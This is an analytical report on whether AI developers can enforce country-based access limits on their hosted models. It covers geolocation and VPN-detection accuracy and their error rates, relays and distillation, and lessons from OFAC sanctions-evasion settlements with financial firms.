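# Can AI Companies Enforce Geographic Limits on Their Models? Evidence from Sanctions Evasion

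## What geographic restrictions on AI models are meant to do

A geographic restriction on an AI model denies access to people or organisations because of where they, or whoever controls them, are located. OpenAI (which makes GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all apply such restrictions. Each publishes a list of supported countries, and none of the lists includes China, Russia or Iran. The restrictions matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can afford to train.

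Such a rule is possible only because these companies keep their models on their own computers or on those of a cloud company. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. Customers send questions and get text back, but they never hold the file. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Gordon (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that people who run such a model on their own machines sidestep both developers and governments.

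### How a request reaches the model

When an engineer in Singapore asks Claude to fix a piece of code, her software sends the text to Anthropic's API, the channel through which programs reach a hosted model, along with a key that identifies the account to bill. Anthropic's computers check the key, apply filters and usage limits, and pass the text to a machine that holds the model. The answer comes back the same way. Requests typed into a chat window follow much the same path, with a login in place of the key. The provider can see a network address, an account, a payment method and the text of the request, but not the person making it or who owns the firm she works for.

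Many businesses buy access through a cloud company instead. To use Claude on Microsoft's cloud, for example, a customer needs a subscription with a valid payment method and a project in one of two data-centre regions, East US2 or Sweden Central, according to Microsoft. "Region" here means the location of the machines, not the customer. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes a "global" setting that sends each request to whichever region has spare capacity, and a regional setting that keeps storage and processing inside one area. Neither setting concerns who the customer is. Because the cloud company opened the account and collects the money, it usually knows the customer better than the developer does.

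Requests also arrive through other firms' products. A model router, for instance, forwards its customers' requests to models from several developers, and those developers may see little beyond the router's account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) therefore covers direct customers and people who reach Claude through cloud providers, authorised resellers and products with Claude built in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that from 20 November 2026 OpenAI would review outside services that give users direct access to its models, and that it requires those partners to investigate suspected violations.

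### Which places the three companies leave out

OpenAI lists the places where it supports its API, and Google does the same for the Gemini API. Neither publishes a separate list of excluded countries, so a country is excluded by being absent. Anthropic's list for Claude also names supported places. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November 2026 versions of that list and found them identical, despite a wave of Russian reports about a new ban. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, named the countries missing from the list. The table gives the OpenAI and Google lists as of June 2026 and Anthropic's as of November.

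| Place | OpenAI API | Google Gemini API | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | absent | absent | absent |
| Hong Kong | absent | absent | absent |
| Venezuela | absent | listed | absent |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | listed | absent | absent |
| Yemen | listed | listed | absent |
| Ukraine | listed "with certain exceptions" | listed | listed, except five regions |

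Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, lists the five Ukrainian regions as Crimea, Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia in *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа к нейросети* (2026). Gordon is the source for Anthropic's Hong Kong entry and adds that the city is outside Beijing's internet controls. Google also suggests that people outside its listed countries try Gemini through its cloud service, Vertex AI, but does not specify there which of them can use it.

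Law alone can't explain why the three companies differ on Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, since all three are subject to the same US law. Some gaps look more like clerical omissions than policy decisions. OpenAI's list, for example, omits Kosovo, which Google's includes.

### Company terms, sanctions law and export controls

A restriction can come from the company's own terms, which bind customers by contract once they open an account. Anthropic permits use only in compliance with its policy on supported regions. Its terms also exclude companies controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever those companies operate. The usual penalty for breaking such terms is loss of the account. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend customers who use its API from a place it does not list as supported, or who offer access to others there.

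Sanctions law prohibits dealing with particular people, companies or banks, and in a few cases with nearly everyone in a country. The Treasury Department administers most US sanctions. The United States has long had broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea. It has no such embargo on China, but it sanctions Chinese companies and individuals by name.

Export controls govern goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country, and the Commerce Department can require a licence depending on the item, destination, recipient or intended use. A familiar example is the Biden administration's 2022 limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls can also apply to hosted models. In June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models. One of them, Fable 5, became available again worldwide on 1 July.

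The evidence suggests that a US provider that turns away an ordinary customer in China today does so mostly by its own choice. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the company's regional exclusions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" and cites no statute or order that compelled them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic has also described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms, including subsidiaries incorporated outside China. This suggests that US law does not require the refusal, since Anthropic's competitors would otherwise be openly breaking it.

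This argument is good for subsidiaries abroad but weaker for customers on the Chinese mainland, which all three companies leave off their lists. The law might require some of those refusals. Whatever its terms, a provider must still refuse a Chinese company that the Treasury has sanctioned, or one that needs an export licence it doesn't have. But the difference between a law and a contract term matters in practice, because the term binds the customer, while the company that wrote it can loosen it or enforce it lightly without answering to a regulator.

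### Four aims that get mixed together

The same country list can serve quite different purposes, and companies rarely separate them.

One purpose is to deny the model to a few rival laboratories or military users. In 2025, Anthropic worried that subsidiaries of Chinese companies could build applications that end up serving military and intelligence services, or could use Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The real targets may number in the dozens. Anthropic excludes far more companies than that because, it argues, Chinese law can compel any of them to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. If so, a provider cannot tell safe Chinese companies from unsafe ones. This is a decent argument for excluding companies, but it does less to explain why a student in Chengdu can't have an account.

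Another purpose is to deny the model to a whole population. Like an embargo, this is meant to weaken an economy by keeping a useful tool out of it. Anthropic came close to this reasoning when it objected to Chinese companies using its models to compete globally with American and allied companies.

A provider may also just want to limit its legal risk. The restriction then succeeds if the company can show a regulator that it took proper care, regardless of what happens to the excluded users afterwards. The exclusion of some regions within Ukraine is easiest to explain this way.

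Another purpose is to slow the spread of a dangerous capability. According to Gordon, Anthropic argued that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release without safeguards, and first gave it to selected institutions, eventually in about 15 countries, so they could look for security holes. Such a delay is presumably meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tool, so it does not need to be permanent.

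### Why a single leak can matter enormously or hardly at all

If a million people in an excluded country try to use a model and the block stops 99% of them, about 10,000 still succeed. That is a great success if the goal is to keep the model out of the country's economy, and one more user makes no real difference to that goal.

Now suppose that 200 hostile groups each make one attempt, and the aim is to keep all of them out. If the attempts are independent, a block that stops 99% of attempts has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of stopping them all, so at least one group gets in about seven times in eight. (Real attempts aren't independent, and a group that fails once will try again, which makes the provider's odds worse.) In general, if each of *n* independent attempts gets through with probability *p*, the block stops a share 1 − *p* of them on average and stops every one with probability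 (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, the average share stays the same, but the chance of stopping every attempt falls towards zero.

Distillation falls between these cases. A laboratory that wants to train on another model's outputs needs a great many of them, so one leaked account with a low usage limit is of little use. But the laboratory can pool the outputs of a thousand small accounts to get what one large account would have supplied, so the relevant measure is the total volume of text that gets out.

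A provider's legal risk depends on who gets past its geographic restrictions. US sanctions law allows civil fines even against a company that didn't know whom it was serving, so a single sanctioned bank could bring a penalty, while ten thousand anonymous hobbyists might cost the provider nothing.

### Four measures for judging the cases

The most obvious measure of a restriction is the share of the targeted use it stopped. This is one minus the ratio of the use that continued to the use that would have taken place without the rule. Nobody observes what would have happened without the rule, so every estimate of the share involves some guesswork. The number of accounts a provider bans is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure this share. A provider that closes 1,000 accounts has stopped very little if their owners open 1,000 more the next day, and one account belonging to a relay (an unauthorised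 reseller that forwards other people's requests) may carry the traffic of hundreds of users.

A restriction can also work by making access harder for people who keep trying to get around it. They may have to pay more, wait longer, put up with an unreliable connection, risk losing an account in the middle of a project, or trust a stranger with confidential text. These obstacles deter casual users long before they deter a well-funded laboratory, so they are more useful against a population than against the few organisations that a government is likely to care about most.

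The third measure is the number of permitted users whom the restriction blocks. Some are false positives, whom a check misidentifies. OpenAI acknowledges in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that customers who connect from an unsupported region may keep seeing an error after they return home. Others lose access because a company refuses more people than its rule requires. According to Life.ru, Russians living abroad complained in 2026 that Anthropic had closed their paid accounts almost as soon as they submitted their passports, although Anthropic had never announced citizenship as a ground for refusal. The written rules allowed these users if they lived in supported countries and had no Russian employer or owner behind their accounts.

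Even a small error rate can remove many permitted users. If a service has a million customers, 1,000 of them prohibited, a check that catches 90% of the prohibited users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would remove 900 prohibited users and 9,990 permitted ones. That is about eleven permitted users for each prohibited one. The check also burdens permitted users who pass if it requires a passport scan or a photograph of their face.

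Finally, displacement occurs when blocked users move to another supplier or model. If every blocked company switches within a week to a substitute that is nearly as good, the restriction has stopped all the targeted use of one product but denied those companies almost no capability. How much this matters again depends on the aim. A provider worried about fines can ignore displacement, while a government trying to delay a dangerous capability should care only whether the substitute has that capability. If Anthropic is right that its competitors don't apply an ownership rule, the nearest substitute available to a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore may be another American frontier model.

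### Why sanctions evasion is useful evidence

Geographic restrictions on AI models are only a few years old, and the companies that enforce them publish little about their failures. Governments have tried for decades to keep money and technology from particular countries, and prosecutors, customs records and trade statistics have documented much of where those efforts failed. The two kinds of restriction share some targets, and people evade them in broadly similar ways, through front companies, intermediaries in permitted countries and false identities. In 2025, for example, Anthropic complained that companies from restricted regions kept reaching its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, a tactic familiar to sanctions lawyers.

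Restrictions on models differ from restrictions on chips mainly in what they deny. A smuggler must take the whole risk again for each restricted chip, whereas a model's answers are text, which is very easy to copy. One account can supply answers to a thousand people, or to a training run, and closing the account does not retrieve the answers it has already passed on. But a user who wants to ask the same model a new question must return to the provider's computers, where the provider has another chance to refuse.

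## How a service works out where a user is, and how often it errs

To refuse requests from certain places, a provider has to infer where each request comes from using indirect evidence, such as the network address of the connection, the time a reply takes to come back, the phone number and payment card on the account, or a passport. Some of this evidence is quite good, but most of it describes a machine or a document rather than the user's location.

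### Looking up the network address

IP geolocation is the cheapest method. Any computer that contacts a website shows it an IP address, and several companies sell databases that match addresses to places. They compile these from registration records, network operators' declarations and sometimes measurements. Each database divides addresses into ranges and gives one location for each range.

Geolocation databases place most people in the right country. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading databases with 37,302 observations from 175 countries, taken from volunteers' measuring devices and schools whose true positions were known. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. Their estimates of more precise location were much less accurate. The median error on mobile networks was between 179 and 207 km, depending on the database,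 against 3 to 16 km on fixed lines. In Africa, 66 to 72% of the estimates were off by more than 100 km. The paid version of one database did no better on mobile connections than the free one.

If a provider only needs to know whether a customer is in Kenya, it doesn't matter that the database has the wrong town. Errors of that kind matter more in Ukraine, where the five regions that Anthropic excludes are only about 200 to 300 km across. A typical error in locating a mobile user there could place someone inside an excluded region when they are outside it, or the reverse. City-level estimates are unreliable even for servers, which rarely move. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested six databases on servers that network operators open to the public for diagnosis, and the most accurate database put 78.3% of them in the right city.

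The figure of under 1% also makes the databases look somewhat more accurate than they are. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that turned up at several sites, because these probably belonged to VPNs or to large groups of customers sharing one address. That was sensible for their purpose, but a provider can't remove such users from its customer base.

The observed errors were clustered. For one group of satellite users in Fiji, two databases placed all 167 observations in the United States, and two placed users from the Turks and Caicos Islands in Jamaica. Each database entry covers a range of IP addresses, so everyone in that range gets the same wrong location until somebody corrects the entry. A 1% error rate can therefore mean that a few customers are misplaced every time, rather than that every customer is misplaced 1% of the time.

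Errors can let people in as well. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) used delay measurements to correct addresses whose recorded locations looked impossible. About 1,900 of them, or 30% of those corrected, turned out to be in a different country. The databases had placed too many of these addresses in Britain, France and Germany and too few in China. (The 30% isn't a general error rate, because the study started with addresses that were already suspect.)

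Even a correct entry may not show where the user is. Mobile companies often carry a roaming customer's data back to the home network before it reaches the internet, so a Chinese tourist in Paris can appear to be in China, and a German in Shanghai can appear to be in Germany. Some firms send all their offices' traffic through one gateway, so an employee in Singapore will appear to be in Hong Kong if the gateway is there.

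### Lists of VPN and proxy addresses

A user can deliberately cause the same error as a company gateway by connecting through a VPN. The site receives the address of the VPN's computer, so geolocation locates that computer instead of the user's. Providers can respond by buying lists of addresses that belong to VPNs and other proxies. The compilers of these lists subscribe to the services, connect through them and record the addresses that appear. *SNITCH* (Schwartz, Manor and Otung, 2025) reports that such lists detect VPN use with up to 95 to 99% accuracy, a range that comes from firms that sell them. The paper adds that the lists nearly always miss new or private servers, which a careful evader would use.

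A service that blocks every listed address also blocks people who aren't trying to hide their location. Many employees must use a VPN to reach their company's files, and other people use one for security on hotel wi-fi.

Blocking by IP address can also block people who have never used a VPN. The older type of IP address ran out years ago, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied these shared addresses at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites. The sites were three times as likely to throttle a shared address as an unshared one, although the median share of automated traffic was almost the same (4.8% against 4.7%). Sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, where one person's misuse can get a whole neighbourhood blocked.

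VPN companies often misstate where their servers are. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, tested 2,269 servers that seven services advertised across 222 countries and territories. A third were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. The censorship-monitoring project *ICLab* (2019) could confirm locations in only 55 of 216 advertised countries, though its test was designed to reject doubtful cases.

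Newer figures vary with the countries tested. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido, 2026) rejected 48 of 221 VPN addresses in 14 countries because they failed a database or delay check. The countries included the United States, France and Brazil, where a VPN company has little reason to pretend its servers are located.

In *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, Dowling, Martins and Donnini found that 17 of 20 VPN services sent some traffic out through a different country from the one they claimed. Widely used databases put about 8,000 of some 150,000 VPN addresses, or around 5%, in the wrong country. That is at least five times the rate that Nabi and colleagues measured for ordinary connections. Dowling, Martins and Donnini work for IPinfo, which sells a competing database, so they have an interest in this result.

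Their explanation is plausible, though, because many databases accept the location that an address's operator declares. If a VPN operator declares that a server is in the Bahamas, these databases list it there even if it is in Miami. This is awkward for a model provider because it gives an intermediary's operator some influence over where the intermediary appears to be.

### What delay can prove

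IPinfo's main evidence against the declared locations is the round-trip time of its test signals, which was often less than a millisecond. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about 200 km per millisecond, so a server that replies after a round trip of *t* milliseconds is at most 100 × *t* km away. If a server answers a computer in Miami in 0.3 milliseconds, it is within 30 km of that computer, even if the database lists it elsewhere.

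Combining several such measurements narrows the location further. Weinberg and colleagues give the example of a machine within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark, which places it roughly in Belgium.

Although a quick reply can rule out distant places, a slow one doesn't show that the user is far away, because cables don't follow straight lines, traffic may take a detour of thousands of kilometres, and busy equipment along the way can delay it. For one measuring station in the study, the best straight-line speed that the data supported was 93.5 km per millisecond, less than half the theoretical limit.

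To detect a VPN, a service can compare two delays on the same connection. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this. The server first sends 100 small messages to the user's browser and keeps the fastest reply as the time for the full round trip. It then probes the visible network address with lower-level messages, which the VPN's computer answers itself if the user is on a VPN. If there is no VPN, the two times should be nearly equal.

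In one example, a user in India reaches an American server through a VPN in Canada. The browser's replies take 250 milliseconds because they travel from the United States to Canada, on to India and back. The network's replies take 35 milliseconds because they come from Canada. The difference of 215 milliseconds shows that the connection has a hidden leg, but not where that leg ends, because at fibre speed 215 milliseconds is enough for a round trip to anywhere on Earth.

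Ramesh and colleagues flagged any connection with a difference above 50 milliseconds. Of 210 direct connections, they wrongly flagged two, or 0.95%, one of them on an Indian mobile network. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 3.4%. Both errors disappeared when they excluded the 4% of measurements in which the probes did not get close enough to the user.

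The reported miss rate of 2.9% needs more care. Of 964 VPN connections, 136 fell below the threshold, which is 14.1%. The lower number leaves out mainly VPN servers within about 650 miles of the user, as well as servers that weren't where the VPN company said they were. A fraud team looking for people who pretend to be on another continent might accept that exclusion. A provider enforcing national borders can't, since some permitted countries are much closer than 650 miles to large cities in restricted ones. Among volunteers who tried the system from their own connections, 36% of VPN sessions passed as direct. (Many of these volunteers were probably using a nearby server for speed or privacy, so the share might be smaller among people trying to appear abroad.)

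The system also depends on machines along the route answering probes, which their owners can prevent. Weinberg and colleagues found that roughly 90% of VPN servers ignored one common type of probe in 2018, but in the later study 94% answered it.

SNITCH avoids this problem by timing replies from computers at known positions near the user's apparent location. It flags the user if their replies take much longer than those from the nearby computers, after allowing for normal variation and errors in the geolocation database. It was 89 to 93% accurate in North America, Europe and Oceania, but less accurate in Africa, South America and parts of Asia, where networks are less stable. Home connections are also slower than the business networks that host most of the comparison computers, which raised the number of false positives. Schwartz and colleagues could not reach a verdict on more than half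 of the 42,000 direct addresses in the experiment, because those addresses had no comparison computer within 200 km.

Either system could also lead a provider to block the wrong customers, because both detect VPNs and many VPN users are permitted customers in permitted countries. The researchers count it as a success when the test detects a Canadian accountant's office VPN in Ireland, but a provider that then blocks her has wrongly blocked a permitted customer. The published error rates therefore probably understate how many customers a provider would wrongly block if it used either system for geographic restrictions.

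### Proxies in people's homes

Residential proxies make address lists much less useful, because the address a service sees belongs to a household. For *Resident Evil*, Mi, Feng and colleagues bought access to these proxies from five sellers in 2017 and recorded 6.18 million addresses in 238 countries and regions. They judged 95% of these to be residential. Public blocklists contained only 2.2%.

The addresses also often change before anyone can list them. *The Invisible Army*, a report from the security company GreyNoise, found that 39% of the distinct addresses behind hostile traffic were home connections, and that 78% of these disappeared before a reputation list could flag them. Closing down a seller has limited effect because sellers share their supply. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* examined a large network that Google disrupted in January 2026 and found that competing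 sellers also offered about nine in ten of its addresses.

Householders may not know that their connection is relaying strangers' traffic. Some install an app without realising that it does this, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* describes devices from major retailers that join relay networks as soon as the owner plugs them in. Spamhaus, an organisation that compiles blocklists, notes that the household can then be unable to send email. A model provider that used similar blocklists could lock out a permitted household because of a device plugged into its television.

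Researchers have tried to recognise these proxies from the rhythm of their traffic instead. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) trained machine-learning classifiers to do this. Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond RTT* that the classifiers had a false-positive rate of 4%. They also showed that a simple change in the timing of the proxy's traffic cut the share of proxies caught by delay-based detection from 99% to 8%.

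They also built a detector that a website could run on its own servers. It caught 98% of proxy connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones, but the test traffic came from one proxy company and from simulated browsing. They did not test this version against a proxy operator who was trying to fool it, though they expected that manipulating the timing of traffic would make it less accurate too. Their more robust detectors compare traffic entering and leaving the household, which an internet provider can see but a model provider cannot.

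### Phones, cards, clocks and passports

Evidence from the account is tied more closely to the person. A phone number's country code shows which country's numbering system it belongs to, and a verification code sent by text shows that the customer can receive messages at that number. Neither shows where the phone is, because emigrants often keep an old number for years so that their bank or parents can reach them, and a customer can borrow a number from someone abroad.

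The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, and so usually the country. The provider can also ask the bank whether the billing address matches its records, although not every bank supports this. A card is harder to fake than a network address because a bank has normally identified the holder, but the holder may be a spouse, an employer or a reseller. If a student from Tehran lives in Toronto and still pays with a relative's card, this check would suggest that the student is abroad, even though most others would place the student in Canada.

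Device settings are weaker evidence of location. A browser can reveal its time zone and preferred language, and software on the user's machine can often read more. China shares its clock time with Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, so the hour alone doesn't distinguish them, though the name of the chosen time zone sometimes does. Travellers leave their laptops on home time, and many people in Latvia or Kazakhstan work in Russian. More fundamentally, *Internet Location Verification* (2018) points out that the user physically possesses the device and can make it report a false location. Requests through an API may carry no browser settings.

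An identity check can establish that a passport is genuine and that the face in a selfie matches the photograph, though it requires the user to give up some privacy. It establishes little about location, because a passport shows citizenship. Supported-region lists concern where people use a model, so a provider that treats citizenship as location would wrongly exclude people such as the Russians abroad who complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they submitted passports. A residence permit would be better evidence of where they live, but it wouldn't show who uses the account next week, or who owns the customer's employer, which a provider must know to apply an ownership rule.

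Academic tests mostly cover the network methods. Companies that check phones, cards and documents seldom publish how often they place a customer in the wrong country, so the risk of relying on those checks is harder to judge.

### Why half the blocked users may be innocent

If one user in a thousand is in a restricted place, a test that catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about eleven permitted users for each restricted one. When restricted users are more common, a larger share of the blocks are correct. If 1 million of a service's 100 million users are in restricted places, the same test will block 900,000 of them and 990,000 permitted users, so only 48% of the blocks are correct.

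If a share *r* of users is restricted, and the test flags a share *c* of them and a share *f* of the others, the share of flagged users who are actually restricted is *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*). When *r* is small, this share depends heavily on *f*.

The same effect appears in real measurements of the residential-proxy detector. When proxies made up about 5% of the test traffic, Ali and colleagues found that 96% of the detector's flags were correct. At 1% the figure was 83%, and at 0.5% it was 71%. It fell because the detector wrongly flagged four of 2,000 direct connections in each test, while the number of proxies to find dropped to only ten in the last one. If one connection in a thousand were a proxy, only about a third of the flags would be correct.

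A second signal can help a great deal. In the table, which continues the example of 100 million users, the second signal has the same 90% and 1% rates as the first. "Independent" means that, within each group, knowing the result of one test does not help the provider predict the result of the other.

| When the provider blocks | Restricted users blocked | Permitted users blocked | Correct blocks |
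|---|---|---|---|
| One signal flags the user | 900,000 | 990,000 | 48% |
| Both of two independent signals flag the user | 810,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Either of two independent signals flags the user | 990,000 | 1,970,100 | 33% |
| Both signals flag the user, but their errors overlap | 855,000 | 297,000 | 74% |

Requiring both signals before blocking a user cuts the number of wrongly blocked users by a factor of 100, but it lets through 190,000 restricted users instead of 100,000. Blocking on either signal stops nearly all the restricted users and also locks out almost 2 million permitted ones.

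The last row is more realistic. It assumes that the second signal flags 30% of the permitted users whom the first wrongly flagged, and 95% of the restricted users whom the first correctly flagged. These two figures are invented, but the second signal still flags 1% of permitted users and 90% of restricted users overall. There are now 30 times as many wrongful blocks as with independent signals.

In practice, errors in location signals are correlated because they share causes. An emigrant's phone number, bank card and passport may all point to the country she left. A company VPN changes both the network address and the delay. Slow networks, shared addresses and coarse database entries occur together in poorer regions, so a permitted user in Lagos may fail several tests without evading any restriction.

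Some restricted users are also much easier to catch than others. An average catch rate of 90% might mean that a service catches nearly everyone who made no effort to hide and almost nobody who did. Someone who has arranged an intermediary in a permitted country will often have arranged a matching phone number and card, and so will pass the second test for the same reason as the first.

A provider can reduce the damage by asking flagged users for more evidence before closing their accounts. In the one-signal example, it would still have to ask 990,000 permitted people for that evidence.

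### The last machine in the chain

Network signals describe the last machine to handle a request before it reaches the provider, and the user may be somewhere else. Better databases and faster probes can't fix this. It often happens for ordinary reasons. If an engineer in Singapore runs her software in a data centre in Virginia, Anthropic sees a connection from Virginia.

Delay measurements can sometimes detect a user beyond a VPN server, because the user's own browser still answers the provider's timing messages. They cannot do this with a relay, which receives the customer's question and then sends the model a separate request under the relay's own account. The relay's software answers the timing messages, so the two delays match, as they should for a direct connection. The provider cannot time the customer's separate connection to the relay.

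The relay may also have a real office address, a local phone number, a valid card and an owner whose passport passes every check. These signals correctly place the relay in a permitted country but contain no information about its customers. A subsidiary that forwards answers to its parent company creates the same problem without any technical disguise. Even an error-free geolocation database would not help in either case.

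The provider can require legitimate intermediaries to check their own customers, as OpenAI does when it makes partners investigate suspected violations. For unauthorised intermediaries, it has to look at account behaviour. Forty accounts may share a payment card, or open within the same hour and send nearly identical requests. One account may be active around the clock, or appear in Toronto and Jakarta ten minutes apart. A provider needs to look for patterns like these, as well as location, to detect large distillation campaigns.

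These signals measure coordination and volume, but many permitted customers are also coordinated and busy. A university may pay for hundreds of students with one card, a support company with night shifts sends requests at all hours, and a traveller who switches on an office VPN can appear to cross an ocean in a minute. The method also works best on large operations, because they leave more traces than a small relay, whose five customers may look much like five employees in an office.

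## Financial sanctions: penalties for blocking too little, and users blocked by mistake

Banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges also have to work out where their customers are, and the US government can fine them when they get it wrong. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that enforces most financial sanctions, publishes a short account of each case it settles. These accounts describe what the company knew about its users' locations, why it served people in Iran or Crimea anyway, and how much it paid. The figures include only users whose records revealed their location, so they leave out anyone who hid it well.

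### Liability without intent

OFAC's civil penalties are based on strict liability, so a company is liable even if it did not know whom it was serving. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that no rule technically requires a company to screen its customers or block IP addresses. But a company that does neither is still liable for every prohibited user it serves, so online businesses with customers abroad now routinely screen users by location.

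Intent does affect the size of the penalty. OFAC first sets a base amount, which depends on whether the company reported the violations itself and whether its conduct was "egregious" (roughly, wilful or reckless). If the conduct was not egregious, the base is half the value of the transactions for a company that reported itself, and an amount per violation from a schedule for one that did not. For egregious violations that the company did not report, the base is the legal maximum. OFAC then adjusts the total for factors such as the company's size, past record and cooperation.

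Companies that report their own violations face a much lower base penalty when the transactions are small. BitGo, a Californian company that manages digital wallets, handled 183 transactions worth $9,127.79 for people in sanctioned places. BitGo did not report itself, and OFAC (2020) set the base penalty at $183,000, or $1,000 per transaction. If BitGo had reported itself, the base penalty would have been half the transaction value, or about $4,564.

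The system is still in force. In September 2026 OFAC moved its penalty rules to a new part of the federal regulations, but the law firm Baker McKenzie says the change only formalized existing practice.

### Location data that companies had but didn't check

BitGo could easily have known where these users were, because it recorded IP addresses at login for security purposes, but it did not use them to enforce sanctions. Until April 2018, a customer needed only a name and an email address to open an account. After that, BitGo asked new customers which country they were in but generally did not verify their answers. It settled for $98,830, although OFAC's release also gives the figure as $93,830.

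BitPay, a payment company in Atlanta, lets shops accept cryptocurrency. It checked whether the shops were in sanctioned places but did not check where their customers were. OFAC (2021) found that BitPay sometimes had a buyer's name, address, email address and phone number, and from November 2017 it also had IP addresses. Over about five years, BitPay processed 2,102 purchases worth about $129,000 for buyers in Crimea, Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Sudan and Syria, and it paid $507,375 to settle with OFAC.

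BitPay then began to block IP addresses from four of these countries and to check the buyers' addresses that shops supplied. It also began to require photo identification and a selfie from anyone paying a bill of $3,000 or more. The identity check would have caught few of the 2,102 purchases in this case, because their total value means that at most 42 could have reached $3,000. The IP and address checks would have had to catch the other 98%. The threshold does spare most buyers from having to show identification for small purchases.

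Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, checked IP addresses only when a customer opened an account. Customers who had signed up elsewhere could trade from Iran. OFAC (2022) counted 826 such transactions between October 2015 and June 2019, worth about $1.68 million. Kraken paid $362,158.70 and agreed to spend another $100,000 on sanctions controls. It also began blocking connections from sanctioned places throughout the life of an account.

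All three companies could have caught the users that OFAC counted without better geolocation, because they already had the addresses. They failed to act on them, which OFAC attributed to carelessness rather than any intention to break the law. Kelley Drye's *Recent OFAC Settlement Highlights Need to Consider IP Address Geolocation Data* describes BitGo's case and one against Amazon as part of a pattern of penalties for companies that don't use all the data they collect.

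This pattern gives companies a reason not to keep login records. A company without them would have been just as liable, but OFAC would have found it much harder to count the violations. BitPay and Kraken still responded by collecting more information about their customers. Kraken, for example, hired a firm that uses AI to look for problems in identity documents.

### Blocks that stopped working without anyone noticing

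Interactive Brokers, a large American online broker, used IP blocking throughout the period OFAC examined, but a software bug and other faults let some customers in Iran, Cuba and Syria through on its desktop and mobile applications. The company did not add Crimea to its block list until May 2019, more than four years after the US embargo on the peninsula began, and it left out Sevastopol, Crimea's largest city, until June 2021. It may have missed Sevastopol when listing regions because the city has its own administrative status.

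More than 200 account holders made nearly 12,000 transactions from these places, according to OFAC (2025). The vast majority had given the company identity information showing that they ordinarily lived somewhere permitted, so an identity check at sign-up would have passed nearly all of them. Their IP addresses were the main evidence of where they were. Some may have been permitted customers on a trip. A German resident who trades from a hotel in Tehran, for example, is receiving a service in Iran. Including several other kinds of sanctions failure, Interactive Brokers had 12,367 apparent violations and paid $11,832,136.

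TradeStation, a broker in Florida, had two layers of blocking. A firewall refused connections from sanctioned countries, and a separate tool checked each user's IP address at login. In April 2018, the company introduced new mobile app software that ran on a server in the United States. This accidentally made the login tool check the address of that server, the last machine in the chain, instead of the customer's. Every mobile user therefore appeared to be in the United States.

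The firewall worked until 21 June 2021, when an employee turned it off to install an update and forgot to turn it back on. It stayed off for almost a year, and in that time customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades worth $4.4 million through the app.

OFAC (2026) also explains why nobody noticed the fault. TradeStation had a program that simulated connections from sanctioned countries, but its internet and cloud providers blocked these connections before they reached the firewall, so the test could not show whether the firewall worked. The company stopped using the program in November 2021 and did not replace it. It also paid for a daily report of blocked attempts, but the subscription lapsed that autumn, and the compliance staff did nothing about the missing reports for more than eight months. TradeStation paid $1,110,661. Earlier in 2021, OFAC had sent it a warning letter about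 different faults in its location blocking.

### Staff who helped customers hide

Senior managers at Binance, a much larger cryptocurrency exchange, knew about the prohibited users and chose to keep them. Binance had identity documents, phone numbers and IP addresses that showed where its users were. It was based outside the United States, but it matched orders from sanctioned countries with orders from American customers, which brought those trades under US sanctions law.

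OFAC (2023) quotes internal messages in which the head of compliance said that Binance was still serving Iranians, but not openly. His deputy wrote that the chief executive kept saying compliance was there "to make Binance APPEAR compliant". When managers discussed blocking American users from the main site, the chief executive wanted a notice that hinted at using a VPN without saying so. Binance also let people trade from IP addresses in sanctioned countries if they had submitted identity documents from somewhere else.

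Between 2017 and 2022 Binance processed 1,667,153 prohibited trades worth about $706 million. It agreed to pay $968,618,825, of which $898.6 million counted as paid through its settlement with the Justice Department. Its managers took this risk even though OFAC estimated that the trades directly earned the company only a few hundred thousand dollars. But Binance would have lost a large part of its trading volume if it had removed the American customers who were on the other side of these trades.

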